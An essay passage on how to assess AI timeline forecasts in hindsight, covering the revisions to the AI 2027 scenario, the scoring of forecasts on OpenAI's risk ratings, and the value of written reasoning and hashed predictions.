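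Neither rule was foolish. As Matthews notes, nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI did not exist. The first rule fails only if institutions would have stayed quiet even if powerful AI were coming. Matthews now believes they would have, partly because businesses were so unprepared for COVID. The pandemic had not happened in 2015, but he could have used the 2008 financial crisis as evidence.

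His mistake was to treat the insurers' silence as nearly conclusive. If they had an 80 per cent chance of ignoring AI in a world where it was coming within fifteen years, and a 95 per cent chance in a world where it was not, their silence should hardly have changed his mind. These numbers are illustrative, but he could have asked at the time how likely the silence was in each case. He could also have taken the possibility seriously without accepting anyone's predicted date.

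His new rule is to trust the people who were right, but choosing a community after it has succeeded tends to make it look more reliable than it is. He mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation often went badly wrong.

### A forecast that changed within the year

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario in which AI surpassed human beings during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since graded the scenario and revised its forecasts in public:

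- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.
- In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates.
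- On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029.

The last change was mainly due to METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent.

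A reader who graded the April 2025 scenario in February might have called it hype, and in November she might have called the same text prophetic. The group was right to change its forecasts in response to new evidence, but a reader should not use that evidence to judge how well the group reasoned in 2025.

The August model deserves some criticism, since events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 4 per cent chance happen only about once in 25 cases. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 times. AI's share would then be about 1.2 times, which is much less remarkable. The following week, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other people's revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* and noted that many sceptics remained. A later assessor will be able to compare the group with both the people who revised their views and the remaining sceptics.

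### What written forecasts make possible

The forecasts in the 2025 survey can be scored because they are probabilities, unlike Minsky's "convinced". The median forecast that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its own models was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but a longer series could.

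Written reasons make it easier to find where an argument failed. An assessor has to guess what Simon and Newell knew about pruning when they made their chess prediction, and how sure they were, but can change one input in Cotra's report and see how far the date moves. Written reasons also help an assessor test accusations about motive, though not settle them. In a discussion at Astral Codex Ten about whether social pressure had fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, a commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. This suggested that Cotra could have adjusted the model in many ways, but the commenter conceded that it did not prove a social motive for the changes.

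A record also lets people correct their memories. During the dispute, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had given AI a 1 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant looked up the tournament report, which seemed to give their estimate as 5 per cent or more. Nobody has been able to look up the letter in which Minsky denied the Life quotation.

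Such uncertain numbers can be useful, though some people think they do more harm than good. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* described refusing to estimate the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars, because reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. That was a good reason not to publish a single figure, but the range was informative, and a later reader could have checked it.

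People still keep some of their beliefs out of published forecasts. One participant in the Open Philanthropy dispute recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by advisers who took seriously the possibility that AI would arrive early, but feared that saying so would encourage others to build it. The participant wished people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text that lets someone keep the text secret and later prove that it existed when the hash was published. The proof requires the forecaster to release the text eventually, and someone whose forecast was wrong has little reason to do so.
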